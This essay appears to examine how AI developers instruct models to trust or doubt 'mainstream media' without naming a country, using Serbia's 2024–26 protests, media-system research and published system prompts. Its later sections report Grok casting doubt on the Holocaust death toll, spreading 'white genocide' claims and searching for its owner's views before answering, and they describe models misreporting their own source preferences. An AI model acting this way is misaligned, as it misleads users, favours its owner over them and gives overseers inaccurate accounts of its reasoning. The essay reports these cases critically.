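# Which country's mainstream media AI models are trained to trust or to doubt

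## What does it mean to tell a model to trust or doubt the mainstream?

"Mainstream media" means the large news organisations that reach most of a country's people and both follow and shape its prevailing opinions. Some speakers use the term neutrally, to distinguish these organisations from small or alternative outlets, while others use it as an insult. The term now also appears in the instructions people write for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that answers questions about the news has to treat some sources as more credible than others, so developers and some governments tell it how to treat the mainstream. Some tell it to respect mainstream sources, while others tell it to be suspicious of them, as xAI did when it told its model Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. A growing number of people get news from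 these models. In the 2026 survey of news habits by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, 10% of people used AI chatbots for news, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

"Trust mainstream sources" doesn't identify any sources unless you know which country is meant, just as "nine o'clock, local time" doesn't identify a moment unless you know the place. A country's mainstream is the set of outlets and accounts that its main news media, institutions and audiences treat as normal and authoritative. Writers tend to leave the country out because they already have one in mind. Maryville University's *What Is Mainstream Media?*, an American explainer, defines the term as "where most Americans get their news". That definition does no harm in an American classroom, but a model with users all over the world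 that applied it would settle questions about Serbian politics by relying on American news sources.

### Media, government, experts and majorities

Even when the country is specified, people use "mainstream" to mean the main news media, the government's official position, the consensus of experts or the opinion of the majority. These mostly agree on uncontroversial subjects in stable countries, which is probably why instructions so often treat them as the same thing, but they diverged in Serbia between 2024 and 2026.

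On 1 November 2024 the canopy of the railway station in Novi Sad, Serbia's second-largest city, collapsed and killed 16 people. Students blamed corruption and led mass protests against it. The protests resulted in an early parliamentary election on 25 October 2026, in which the students' movement won 53% of the vote and the party of longtime leader Aleksandar Vučić won almost 39%, according to AFP's *Serbian student movement eyes power after election triumph* (2026).

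Serbian officials blamed foreigners for the protests. Vučić called them a "colour revolution", meaning a foreign-backed overthrow disguised as a popular uprising. His foreign minister, in the Serbian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Đurić*, accused the organisers of trying to change the government by force "against the will of the majority". But polls found that most citizens supported the protests and attributed them to legitimate grievances, as the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Manufactured Threat* (2025) reports. The official position also changed with the audience. According to IWM's *Serbia’s Protesters Are Standing Alone—And Winning*, Serbian diplomats were advised to tell Western audiences that Russia was behind the students, while Vučić blamed the West at home.

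It is harder to say which news media are mainstream in Serbia. Companies with ties to the political elite own all four national commercial channels, which "effectively closes the mainstream media to reporting critical of the government", according to the Reuters Institute's *Serbia*. Global Voices' *Pro-government campaign against student protests attempts to justify repression in Serbia* (2025) describes how pro-government outlets presented the students as a threat to the stability of the state. Yet N1, a cable channel critical of the government, was the most trusted news source and tied with the public broadcaster RTS as the most used, at 38% of respondents each, according to NUNS's *Reuters Institute study*. A definition of the mainstream based on licences and ownership would therefore point to the national channels, while one based on audience and trust would have to include N1.

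Expert consensus bears on narrower questions, such as why the canopy fell. *Egyetemistatüntetések, blokádok, polgári ellenállás Szerbiában 2024 novemberétől* (Szerbhorváth, 2025) recounts that Ana Brnabić, the speaker of parliament, said in August 2025 that she thought the collapse was planned sabotage, and that the criminal investigation was still open that December. Structural engineers can in principle settle why the canopy fell, but they have no special authority on whether the students deserved to win.

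### Four candidate countries

Suppose that during the protests, a member of Romania's Hungarian minority asked a US-built model, in Hungarian, what was happening in Serbia. "Mainstream media" could mean the media of the United States, where the developer is based; Romania, the user's country; Hungary, whose language the user wrote in; or Serbia, where the protests were taking place.

A model with an American default would use wording close to that of the Associated Press, the US news agency. The agency's *From protests to election, Serbia's students mount a challenge to populist strongman* (Gec, 2026) refers to "mass anti-corruption protests" and a "former authoritarian president". The model's answer would put corruption first and state as fact that the government is authoritarian. The tone of foreign coverage also changes over time. Mašina's *Fear as strategy and Europe’s Passivity* traces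 how it moved from admiration for the students to criticism of nationalist symbols at one of their rallies, and later to sharper criticism of Vučić.

A model that defaulted to Hungary's mainstream media would have given nearly the opposite account. Viktor Orbán's government controlled over 80% of the country's media until voters removed it in April 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026). In February 2025 Orbán stood beside Vučić and said that events in Serbia were "being induced" and "instigated", as Telex's *Orbán* (2025) reported, and Hungarian Conservative carried the Hungarian foreign minister's description of the protests as an attempted colour revolution. Hungary had a stake in the matter, because the station renovation was part of the Belgrade–Budapest railway project. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, points out that the project rested on closed-door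 deals between the leaderships of Serbia, Hungary and China. But Szerbhorváth notes that the media of Vučić's allies tended not to report the protests, and that the rest of the Hungarian press lost interest after the beginning. A model that followed Hungarian coverage might therefore blame foreign agents for the protests, or have very little to say about them.

Romania is the least predictable of the four. The Reuters Institute's *Romania* (2026) reports that the most used news brand, Pro TV, has a Czech owner, that other large outlets have Romanian, Swiss or Turkish owners, and that the two biggest parties pay some news organisations for goodwill. When the investigative site Recorder released a documentary on Romania's "captured" courts, the public broadcaster TVR showed it, while two news channels called it a concerted attack by hostile forces. A Romanian default could therefore supply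 either of the two frames that competed over Serbia. The user in this case reads Hungarian, and Atlatszo.ro found that by June 2021 the largest Hungarian-language media group in Transylvania had been built with about €20 million from the Hungarian government. *Before losing the elections, Orban paid 5 million euros*, by I.Ghe., reports that another €5 million followed shortly before the 2026 election. Choosing Romania's press for this user may therefore lead back to Hungary's.

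A model that defaulted to Serbia's mainstream media would draw on the outlets closest to the event, which have the most reporters there. However, people disagree about which of those outlets count as mainstream.

Telling a model which country's mainstream media to trust or doubt also requires specifying a date. *Serbian public broadcaster apologizes for years of one-sided news coverage* (Meduza, 2026) reports that the day after the October election, a presenter on Radio Television of Vojvodina, a regional public broadcaster, read out an on-air apology for years of one-sided and uncritical reporting. The Hungarian public channel M1 had already apologised for lying, after Orbán's defeat. Both are formally public broadcasters, which are publicly funded but editorially independent, whereas a government decides the editorial line of state-controlled media. A model that learned before 2026 to trust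 these channels because they were public broadcasters would be trusting reporting for which they have since apologised.

### Where a model picks up its stance

A model can acquire a stance towards sources at four points, and at each one the stance can become tied to a particular country's media without anyone having chosen that country.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, mostly from the web. It picks up the reputations of news outlets from which names tend to follow "according to" and which tend to appear near "tabloid" or "propaganda", without being given a list of reliable newspapers. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, reports that they have built-in expectations about how credible particular news brands are, and that these expectations affect their output. The study covers eight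 outlets and compares the models with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which it calls "Anglophone-centric". A country's media market can shape these expectations through the text it produces. Developers gather the text that exists, and the text that existed in Hungarian came largely from a market that one government dominated. Experiments are needed to show how far state media can influence a model in this way.

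Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers, including its tone and its stance on disputes. Typically people, or other models working from written guidelines, compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rater in Ohio who checks an answer about Novi Sad, Serbia, will probably use their usual sources. If they mark down an answer for relying on the news channel N1 because they have never heard of it, the model learns a little about which country's outlets to rely on, even though no guideline mentions a country.

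The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. An instruction such as "Prefer mainstream sources" doesn't name a country, so the model infers one from its training and from cues such as the language of the question. The same instruction may therefore point to American outlets for a user who writes in English and to Hungarian outlets for a user in Romania who writes in Hungarian.

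The last method is retrieval, in which the system searches the web or a database for documents and the model uses them in its answer. Someone has to decide what the search covers. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) sought "a wide variety of news sources" and carefully balanced its list between left, centre and right. Eight of the ten outlets were American and two were British. The list is sensible for a study of American readers, but it varies only along the American political spectrum, and a developer who reused the database for a general chatbot would also carry over its focus on American politics.

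The four stages can conflict. On 26 October 2026 the Hungarian portal Index, which the Reuters Institute counts among the pro-Orbán outlets, published *Információkat hallgattunk el* ("We withheld information"; Simon, 2026), a plain report of the Vojvodina broadcaster's apology. A model that searched in Hungarian that evening could have found the report, but it would have had to weigh it against the older story of foreign agents in its pretraining text.

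### Trust and doubt as amounts

Deference means giving a source's claim weight because of who makes it, without checking the evidence oneself. It comes in degrees, and Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a way to measure them. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The two tables in a pair differ in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions are equally plausible. The model must choose between them. The researchers first record the probability that it gives to version A when neither table has a source, and then the probability when each table carries one, say a civil registry for A and a social media user for B. The difference is the source preference:

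source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

If the model moves from 50% to 70%, the registry's name has added 20 percentage points. A difference of zero means that naming the sources changed nothing, and a negative difference means that it helped B.

Across 13 openly available models, researchers found a consistent order of preference, with government sources first, newspapers second, and private persons and social media users last. But the preference could flip when the researchers simply repeated the less credible source's claim. This is a problem for retrieval in a captured media market, where a search may well return one owner's story under several names. The researchers also asked the models outright to rate two sources. The answers were an imperfect guide to the models' behaviour, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the stated preference ran significantly against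 the one they acted on.

This ranking of sources may not carry over to disputed politics, because the models are fairly small and now old, and a registry is the better authority on a date of birth. The researchers also worked in English and modeled the names of their invented newspapers on American titles, such as "The … Herald", so the results don't show how much weight the same models would give to a paper with a Hungarian or Serbian name.

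Doubt, like trust, comes in degrees. "Be sceptical of the media" could mean that a model should give a source somewhat less weight than before, give it no weight and judge the claim on other evidence, or treat the source's word as a reason to believe the opposite.

An instruction to doubt the mainstream, like an instruction to trust it, has to refer to a particular country's media, because it must settle which account the model discounts and what replaces it. The model could in principle say that it does not know. But when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most of the models still picked one of the two versions most of the time, though they had too little information to choose. A model told to doubt one account is therefore likely to adopt the next one available.

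For the user in Romania, the answer then depends on which media the model doubts. If it doubts the American mainstream, it favors Vučić's and Orbán's account, in which foreign agents are behind the students. If it doubts Serbia's national television, it favors the students' own account, which is roughly what the Associated Press reports. If "mainstream" means the channel that Serbs use and trust most, the model doubts N1, which Vučić has regularly attacked as anti-Serbian.

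## How do countries differ in what their mainstream media are?

N1 can be both Serbia's most trusted news channel and, to Vučić, an anti-Serbian one, because Serbs disagree about which opinions a normal news programme may treat as respectable. Media scholars commonly describe such disagreements using a model from *The 'Uncensored War'* (1986), a study of reporting on Vietnam by the American scholar Daniel Hallin. It divides political opinions into three spheres according to how journalists treat them. The sphere of consensus holds views that journalists assume everyone shares, so they state them as fact and don't look for an opponent to quote. The sphere of legitimate controversy holds disputes between parties, candidates and legislators, where journalists feel bound to report both sides. The sphere of deviance holds views that journalists leave out, or mention in order to expose or mock.

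Rosen (2009) draws the model as a doughnut, with consensus in the hole, legitimate debate in the ring and deviance outside. The duty to be balanced applies only inside the ring. Two reporters in different countries can follow this same rule and produce opposite accounts, because countries differ in what they treat as legitimate debate.

The range of opinions that the media treat as debatable also changes over time. In the American media, the opinion that the Vietnam War was a mistake went from deviant to debatable. Hallin read all of the New York Times's Vietnam coverage from 1961 to 1965 and a sample of hundreds of television reports from 1965 to 1973, and concluded that critical reporting spread mostly as officials and members of Congress came to disagree about the war.

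### Whose debate the press follows

In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett turned this pattern into a testable hypothesis in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*. Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the range of opinions in their news and editorials to the range they hear among powerful officials. The press reports a dispute when Congress and the White House disagree, but reports little debate when they agree, whatever the public thinks. People with other views still appear in the news, but usually when they protest or break the law, which makes them look bad.

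Bennett's test case was American policy on Nicaragua, where the Reagan administration wanted Congress to fund the contras, a rebel army fighting the left-wing government. Two coders read summaries of 2,148 news articles and opinion pieces published in the New York Times from January 1983 to October 1986. They recorded each opinion on the policy, who held it and which way it leaned. Of the 889 opinions in the news articles, 604 came from American government officials and bodies and 139 came from domestic sources outside government. Polls found that, on average, almost 60% of Americans opposed the policy, but the news articles referred to polls only 30 times.

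The most telling evidence comes from 1986, when the White House ran a campaign accusing vulnerable members of the House of being soft on communism, and the House gave in and voted for military aid. Critics in Congress then accounted for 5% of all opinions in the Times, down from 19% in the period just before. Opposition on the paper's own opinion pages fell to the bottom of its earlier range at the same time, although the Times had a liberal reputation and three of its regular columnists kept attacking the policy. Across the 17 periods in Bennett's study, congressional and editorial opposition rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.63 or 0.76 depending on the measure.

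One weakness of the correlation is that Bennett measured opposition in Congress by counting how often the Times reported it, so the figure compares the paper's news pages with its opinion pages. If editors had lost interest in the critics, both counts would have dropped even if Congress had kept arguing. The vote is on record, though, and it did change. The study also covers only one newspaper and one issue, and Bennett expected indexing to work best on military affairs, foreign policy, trade and the economy at large. Even on those subjects, American journalists have sometimes reached a view before officials did. During the Tet offensive of 1968, reporters in Vietnam quickly decided that American policy was failing.

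Bennett also recounts asking the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw why the networks had stopped covering El Salvador after Congress agreed on it. Brokaw replied by asking what the media were supposed to do once Congress had stopped talking about it.

Hallin and Bennett both wrote about the United States, but their mechanism needs only a press and a political class, and every country has its own. Bennett did not count opinions from Nicaragua's government or the contras, which was reasonable in a study of how Americans made American policy. The same limit matters a good deal for a language model. Suppose a developer tells a model to treat a question as open only if the mainstream does. A model following the American mainstream in the summer of 1986 would have treated Nicaragua as a nearly settled question, and the people living through the war would have had little part in settling it.

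### Four dimensions and three models

If every country's press follows its own political class, it matters how closely it does so and through which outlets. *Comparing Media Systems* (Hallin and Mancini, 2004) is the standard comparison and covers 18 countries in Western Europe and North America. A media system here means a country's news outlets together with their owners, funding, law, audiences and ties to politics. The book compares these systems on four dimensions.

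The first difference is in the newspaper market, above all whether a mass-circulation press ever developed. In 2000, Norwegians bought 720 newspapers per 1,000 adults and Greeks bought 78. Newspapers in northern Europe carried news from politicians to ordinary citizens, while those in southern Europe carried arguments between members of a small, educated elite, and most people there relied on television. Archives of respectable national dailies from Athens and Oslo are therefore different kinds of records.

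The second dimension is political parallelism, or how closely the media reflect the country's political divisions. Denmark was an extreme case in the early twentieth century, when each town had four newspapers, one for each major party. A country's media can offer a range of political views through external pluralism, where each outlet takes a side and readers find the range by reading several, or through internal pluralism, where each outlet tries to cover the range itself.

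The third is journalistic professionalism, roughly how far journalists govern themselves by their own standards, and the fourth is the role of the state as owner, funder and regulator. Public broadcasting shows how much the state's role can vary. Professionals run the BBC at some distance from politicians. In France under de Gaulle, the government controlled broadcasting directly. Italy in the 1980s divided its three public channels between the Christian Democrats, the secular parties and the Communists, so what Italian public television reported depended on the channel.

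Hallin and Mancini found that particular positions on the four dimensions tend to occur together, and grouped the countries into three models.

| Model | Countries | Newspapers | Ties to politics | Journalists and the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarized Pluralist | France, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain | Small circulation, elite readers | Strong; outlets take sides and favour commentary | Weaker professionalism; governments or parties control public broadcasting |
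| Democratic Corporatist | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland | Very large circulation | Strong in the past, now moderate | Strong professionalism; active state that protects press freedom |
| Liberal | Britain, Canada, Ireland, United States | Medium circulation, commercial | Weak, except in British newspapers | Strong professionalism; limited state role, though public broadcasting is strong in Britain and Ireland |

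Hallin and Mancini warn repeatedly that these are ideal types, which real countries fit only roughly. Britain, for example, leans towards the Democratic Corporatist group, and France falls between two models. Hallin and Mancini also call the idea of a single Anglo-American journalism partly a myth.

The difference between internal and external pluralism is probably the most useful part of this for anyone instructing a model. Under internal pluralism, each big outlet tries to cover the range of political views, so one or two outlets give a fair idea of what the country treats as normal. Under external pluralism, the outlets divide that range between them, and a sample that small gives a party line. An instruction to "follow the mainstream" then requires a sample of outlets that matches the country's politics, chosen by someone who knows those politics well enough.

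The classification also goes out of date. In 2004 Hallin and Mancini wrote that nobody could coherently map American media from left to right, as Germans do with the Frankfurter Allgemeine and the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Most Americans who follow politics could now do this fairly easily, starting with Fox News.

### Does it work outside the West?

The book's models are based on 18 rich Western democracies, and it says they won't apply to most other regions "without considerable adaptation". Scholars applied them elsewhere anyway, and in 2012 Hallin and Mancini responded with *Comparing Media Systems Beyond the Western World*, a volume of studies by specialists on Israel, Poland, Lithuania, Brazil, South Africa, Russia and China, among others. Their introduction says the project risked producing the universal scheme they had hoped to avoid, because it asked every contributor to start from a Western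 framework.

The models fitted poorly outside the countries they were built on. Poland fitted best, about halfway between the Polarized Pluralist and Liberal types, and East European researchers had already begun to describe the "Italianization" of their media. Adrian Hadland called South Africa a square peg in round holes. Hallin and Mancini write that placing China on the same diagram "would simply be silly".

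The four dimensions did better, because one can ask about any country what the state does and how independent its journalists are. Political parallelism needs the most rethinking, because it assumes that parties compete for power. Where only one party matters, an outlet can't reveal its politics by choosing between parties. The 2012 volume also leaves large gaps. It has no chapter on India, the largest democracy, and most of its cases are big and fairly rich.

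Other researchers tested whether the three models appear even in the West when they measured the dimensions and grouped countries statistically. In *Hallin and Mancini Revisited* (2014), Brüggemann, Engesser and colleagues sorted 17 of the countries into four clusters, which they named northern, central, western and southern. The Nordic countries formed their own cluster, with generous press subsidies. Britain was grouped with Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and Portugal with the United States. In 2022, Edda Humprecht and colleagues repeated the analysis with 30 countries and added measures such as online news use. They found three clusters. Two matched the Democratic Corporatist and Polarized Pluralist models, but a "hybrid" group between them replaced the Liberal model.

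The number of groups depends on which countries and measures are included, which is normal for this kind of analysis and a reason not to rely much on any one grouping. The more important finding is that by 2022 the Liberal model no longer described a distinct set of countries, because English-language discussions of "mainstream media" tend to assume that model's picture of neutral, commercial, professional news. Looking back after ten years, Hallin and Mancini thought that researchers had come to rely too heavily on numbers to study systems that are complicated and keep changing. *Comparing media systems in the digital age* (Wang and Sun, 2026) follows the original 18 countries over time, using a method that lets a country belong partly to a model.

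Sparks makes a more basic criticism in *Re-conceptualizing Media Systems*, questioning whether one country's press, television and other media are consistent enough with each other to count as a single system. Hallin and Mancini had already noted that a country's newspapers often take sides while its broadcasters stay neutral, and that Quebec and Catalonia differ from the rest of Canada and Spain. Mancini later argued that digital media weaken the parties, states and news organisations on which the scheme was based. Hallin (2020) would keep the concept of a media system but revise it.

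Both sides have a point, though Sparks's objection matters more in practice when choosing sources. Serbia's national channels and N1 operate in the same country under the same laws, but a model that averaged them would describe neither accurately. States still license and fund broadcasters and prosecute their journalists within national borders, so the country remains a good starting point, as long as differences within it are also considered.

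### Who decides what a state outlet publishes

Ownership alone is a bad guide to state influence. The BBC and China's Xinhua are both public bodies, and a private channel can take its line from a minister. The State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, therefore looks at three things for each company: who funds it, who owns and governs it, and who controls its editorial line. As Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, describe the scheme, the answers put an outlet on one of seven levels, from most to least controlled:

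1. State-controlled media
2. Public media that the government has captured
3. Private media that the government has captured
4. Editorially independent media that the state both pays for and manages
5. Editorially independent media that the state pays for but doesn't manage
6. Editorially independent media that the state manages but doesn't pay for
7. Independent public media, which the state neither pays for nor manages

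The important division is between levels three and four, because from level four onward editors rather than the government control what an outlet publishes. Li and colleagues use this division to sort outlets into "controlled" and "independent" when they measure how much state media content there is in web data. The 2025 edition classes China's Xinhua and Qatar's Al Jazeera as State Controlled, Serbia's news agency Tanjug as captured, and South Korea's Yonhap as Independent Public.

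These labels can change quickly. In 2025 the Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to State Controlled. Under the previous year's labels, every American state-media page in the data would have counted as independent. Under the new ones, 58% of the English-language pages count as controlled, including pages that Voice of America published a decade earlier. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem of applying one year's labels to older articles. A developer who blocks "controlled" outlets would have the same problem, because the block would exclude an outlet's old articles as well as its new ones.

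### Scoring press freedom

State media are only part of a country's press, so researchers who want a single score for the whole press usually use the World Press Freedom Index. Reporters Without Borders, a campaign group based in Paris, publishes the index every year and scores each country from 0 to 100, where higher means freer. The group combines a count of abuses against journalists with a questionnaire about a country's politics, economy, laws, society and the safety of its reporters. The group selects the journalists, academics, researchers and human rights defenders who fill in the questionnaire.

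The two kinds of rating can conflict, as the 2025 editions show for six countries. Scores are rounded, and the middle column covers the state outlets in Li and colleagues' data.

| Country | State outlets in 2025 | Press freedom score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Independent | 92 |
| South Africa | Controlled | 76 |
| United States | Mixed | 65 |
| Hungary | Controlled | 63 |
| Serbia | Controlled | 54 |
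| China | Controlled | 15 |

South Africa has a free private press alongside state outlets that the Monitor classes as controlled, so its two ratings measure different things. Orbán's government still dominated Hungary's media at the time, yet the country scored within three points of the United States. A rule telling a model to trust the press of any country scoring above 60 would have included both. The figures for Hungary and Serbia predate the 2026 elections.

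Critics of the index mostly object to its questionnaire. India ranks near the bottom, and its government has told parliament that it rejects the ranking because the sample is very small and the method opaque. A government with a poor score has an obvious motive to say this, but the complaint has some merit. The campaign group that publishes the index doesn't name its respondents, a handful of them can determine a country's result, and the group probably finds them among people who share its idea of a free press. People who think a journalist's first duty is to social harmony would answer differently, and they are less likely to be surveyed.

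Defenders reply that the abuse count doesn't rest on opinion in the same way, and that anonymity protects respondents who could go to prison for their answers. They can also cite Lee Becker and colleagues, who compared several ratings in 2007 and found that those of Reporters Without Borders and Freedom House, an American organisation, largely agreed. This agreement makes careless scoring an unlikely explanation for a country's position. It is weaker evidence against a shared outlook, since two Western organisations could agree because they start from the same assumptions.

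The objections above cast doubt on the gap of two or three points between the press freedom scores of the United States and Hungary, but not on the 77-point gap between Norway and China. Even a perfectly accurate score would measure only how freely journalists can work, not which outlets people treat as normal or whether those outlets are right about a particular event.

### The Iraq war in 2003

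Free presses can disagree sharply, as they did over the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. In October 2002 Congress authorised the use of force by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, where most leading Democrats voted in favour. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had just won re-election while opposing the war, and France was threatening to veto it at the United Nations. If Bennett is right, the American press should have treated the case for invading as nearly settled, while the press in much of Europe should have treated it as open or rejected it.

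In a 2010 study of American coverage, Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino analysed all 1,434 evening news stories about Iraq on ABC, CBS and NBC in the eight months before the invasion. Bush administration officials were the most quoted sources, the coverage as a whole favoured war, and viewers hardly heard from anti-war groups or Democratic opponents. This pattern fits indexing, but the networks also regularly reported opposition from abroad, chiefly from Iraqi officials and from governments such as France's.

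American viewers could hear the case against the war, but mostly from foreigners, and often from the government their own country was about to attack. In Hallin's terms, an opinion presented this way is unlikely to enter the sphere of legitimate controversy. This also makes a simple count of viewpoints harder to interpret, because a model trained on these broadcasts would have been exposed to the anti-war argument many times, but usually from speakers whom American audiences had little reason to trust.

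Daniela Dimitrova and Jesper Strömbäck compared the New York Times with Sweden's Dagens Nyheter. The articles they studied come from the weeks of the invasion, so they show where the two countries' presses stood after the debate. Both papers covered the fighting extensively. The Swedish paper gave more space to anti-war protests and to who was responsible for the war, and its tone was more negative. The American paper relied more on government and military sources.

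Comparing two newspapers can't show why they differed. Sweden and the United States belong to different models in Hallin and Mancini's scheme, but Sweden's government also opposed the invasion, so either the media system or the political debate could explain the gap. Britain helps a little because it shares a model with the United States and joined the invasion, yet its press split. The Daily Mirror campaigned against the war and the Sun for it. The governing party had split too, and 139 Labour members of parliament voted against their own prime minister's case for war. That fits Bennett's account, although British newspapers generally take sides more readily than American ones.

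American opinion shifted later. In an interview with Vox Publica, Hallin attributed the loss of public support more to a growing awareness of the war's cost than to particular events such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. By then inspectors had failed to find the weapons stockpiles cited to justify the invasion, and in May 2004 the New York Times said that some of its prewar reporting had not been rigorous enough. A model given the same instruction to follow the American mainstream on Iraq would have answered one way in February 2003 and another way two years later.

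## What do developers tell their models about the mainstream?

The American developers xAI (Grok), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) have published detailed instructions on how their models should treat sources and disputes. They write about "mainstream authority", "reliable sources" and a view's "level of acceptance", but hardly ever name the country where a source is mainstream or a view is accepted. A model following any of these instructions in March 2003 would have had to choose between the American and the Swedish press by itself.

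### How xAI told Grok to doubt

Elon Musk controls both xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, and the social network X, where Grok replies to posts. In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and the company removed the instruction after people noticed it. The instruction didn't mention the media, but it would have excluded much of the American and European press on this subject, however good their evidence.

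On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated posts with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white South Africans are the victims of a campaign of extermination. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that xAI attributed the replies to an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* concludes that someone had instructed Grok to take the claim seriously, and notes that the Trump administration had granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans that week. In South Africa itself, a court had dismissed the idea of a white genocide as imaginary in February, and the claim seemed like an open question mainly to people in the United States.

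In the prompts it then published, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Read literally, the second instruction is modest, because a model that checks a newspaper's evidence before repeating its claim isn't deferring blindly and may still agree with the newspaper. But the instruction treats authority and media as one thing and gives no way to distinguish a well-supported mainstream account from a badly supported one.

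Grok's answer about the Holocaust shows what can go wrong. Rolling Stone reported that in mid-May Grok told a user that mainstream sources put the number of Jews murdered by Nazi Germany at around six million, but that it was sceptical of the figure without primary evidence because people can manipulate numbers for political ends. Primary evidence is abundant. Historians in several countries have worked out the toll from German wartime documents, deportation records and censuses, so the expert consensus doesn't depend on any one country's press.

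The Grok account later blamed a "programming error" of 14 May and said xAI had corrected it the next day. It still said that academics debate the exact figure, which is true but irrelevant. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence because the model may make it up, and Platformer gives the same warning about Grok's account of the South African episode. xAI's statement confirmed the unauthorised change. But the prompts the company published after correcting that change included the sentence about mainstream authority, so xAI evidently approved of that sentence.

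On 6 July 2025 xAI told Grok to look for "diverse sources representing all parties" on current events and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. It also told Grok that it didn't need to repeat this assumption to users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that some users saw the change as a renewed lean to the right.

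In May xAI warned Grok against giving the media too much weight. In July it told the model to err towards distrust, but only of "subjective" viewpoints, and recognising those requires knowledge of a country's politics. When the Associated Press calls Vučić authoritarian, an American reader will probably take it as a description and a Vučić voter as an opinion. Identifying "all parties" requires the same knowledge. In Serbia the parties to the dispute were the students and the government, but a model that applies American categories might look for a liberal and a conservative.

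The New York Times tested the effect of such edits by asking Grok the same political questions under different versions of the prompt. According to The Decoder's summary, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A few sentences in a system prompt can therefore change a model's stance within days and at almost no cost, but they don't remove all the leanings it learned in training. The Times measured left and right in the American sense, so its test can't show whether Grok's view of the Hungarian or Indian press also changed.

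### When Grok looked up its owner

xAI released Grok 4 a few days after the July edit, and users soon noticed that on contested subjects it searched for Musk's opinions before answering. In one case that The Decoder describes, a question about US immigration policy led to the step "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". A question about the best type of mango led to no such search. Nothing in the official system prompt told the model to consult Musk.

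According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then added lines to the prompt, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded. They required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

xAI had told Grok to distrust the media and hadn't told it whom to trust instead, so the model found somebody, as the results of Schuster and colleagues would suggest. "Independent analysis" removes Musk from that position without filling it. The model's analysis still draws on the text it learned from and the pages it retrieves, and both have countries of origin.

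The prompt improved in one respect with *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025 (2025)*, a copy from 13 July that extends the assumption of bias to viewpoints from "media and X users". Until then, Grok had instructions to suspect the press but none to suspect posts on X, its owner's platform. The same version also instructs Grok to base politically incorrect claims on empirical evidence rather than anecdotes.

This record may be incomplete. After Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages on 8 July, xAI blamed prompt text that included encouragement not to fear offending the politically correct. Willison points out that this text doesn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. By April 2026, Willison (2026) was describing Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. If that is right, xAI has stopped keeping its May 2025 promise. Collections such as *System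 Prompts Leaks* list a prompt for Grok 4.2, but developers don't confirm that leaked prompts are complete or still in use.

### OpenAI's reliable sources

OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach to sources. Its public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" (OpenAI, 2025). On subjects with several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". These passages don't list reliable outlets or specify whose acceptance counts.

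Acceptance and evidence usually support the same answer about the shape of the Earth, but not about questions like Kosovo's statehood. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and more than 100 countries recognise it, while Serbia, Russia, China and Spain don't. No experiment can settle whether it ought to count as a state, so a model has to rely mostly on "level of acceptance", and the result depends on whether the model counts the views of governments, Serbs, Kosovans or people in general.

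OpenAI uses the word "mainstream" when it asks the model to present "less mainstream cultural, religious, or political traditions or institutions" with proper context and respect. Its example is a question about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI's preferred answer is good because it explains why people trust these councils and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. The answer OpenAI rejects says that modern courts should replace the councils. The guidance makes the description politer but keeps an outsider's idea of what is normal. In some Pashtun districts, the jirga is the ordinary way to settle a quarrel and the state court is the unfamiliar institution.

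Another example assumes a country without naming one. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved reply begins "Absolutely!" and then mentions family, friends and national values. The rejected reply brings up marginalised communities and social justice, which suggests that the example is about the Fourth of July and an American argument over it. The approved reply seems right for a user in Ohio. But if a Serb in northern Kosovo asked the same question about 17 February, Kosovo's Independence Day, a cheerful yes would take a side on whose country it is.

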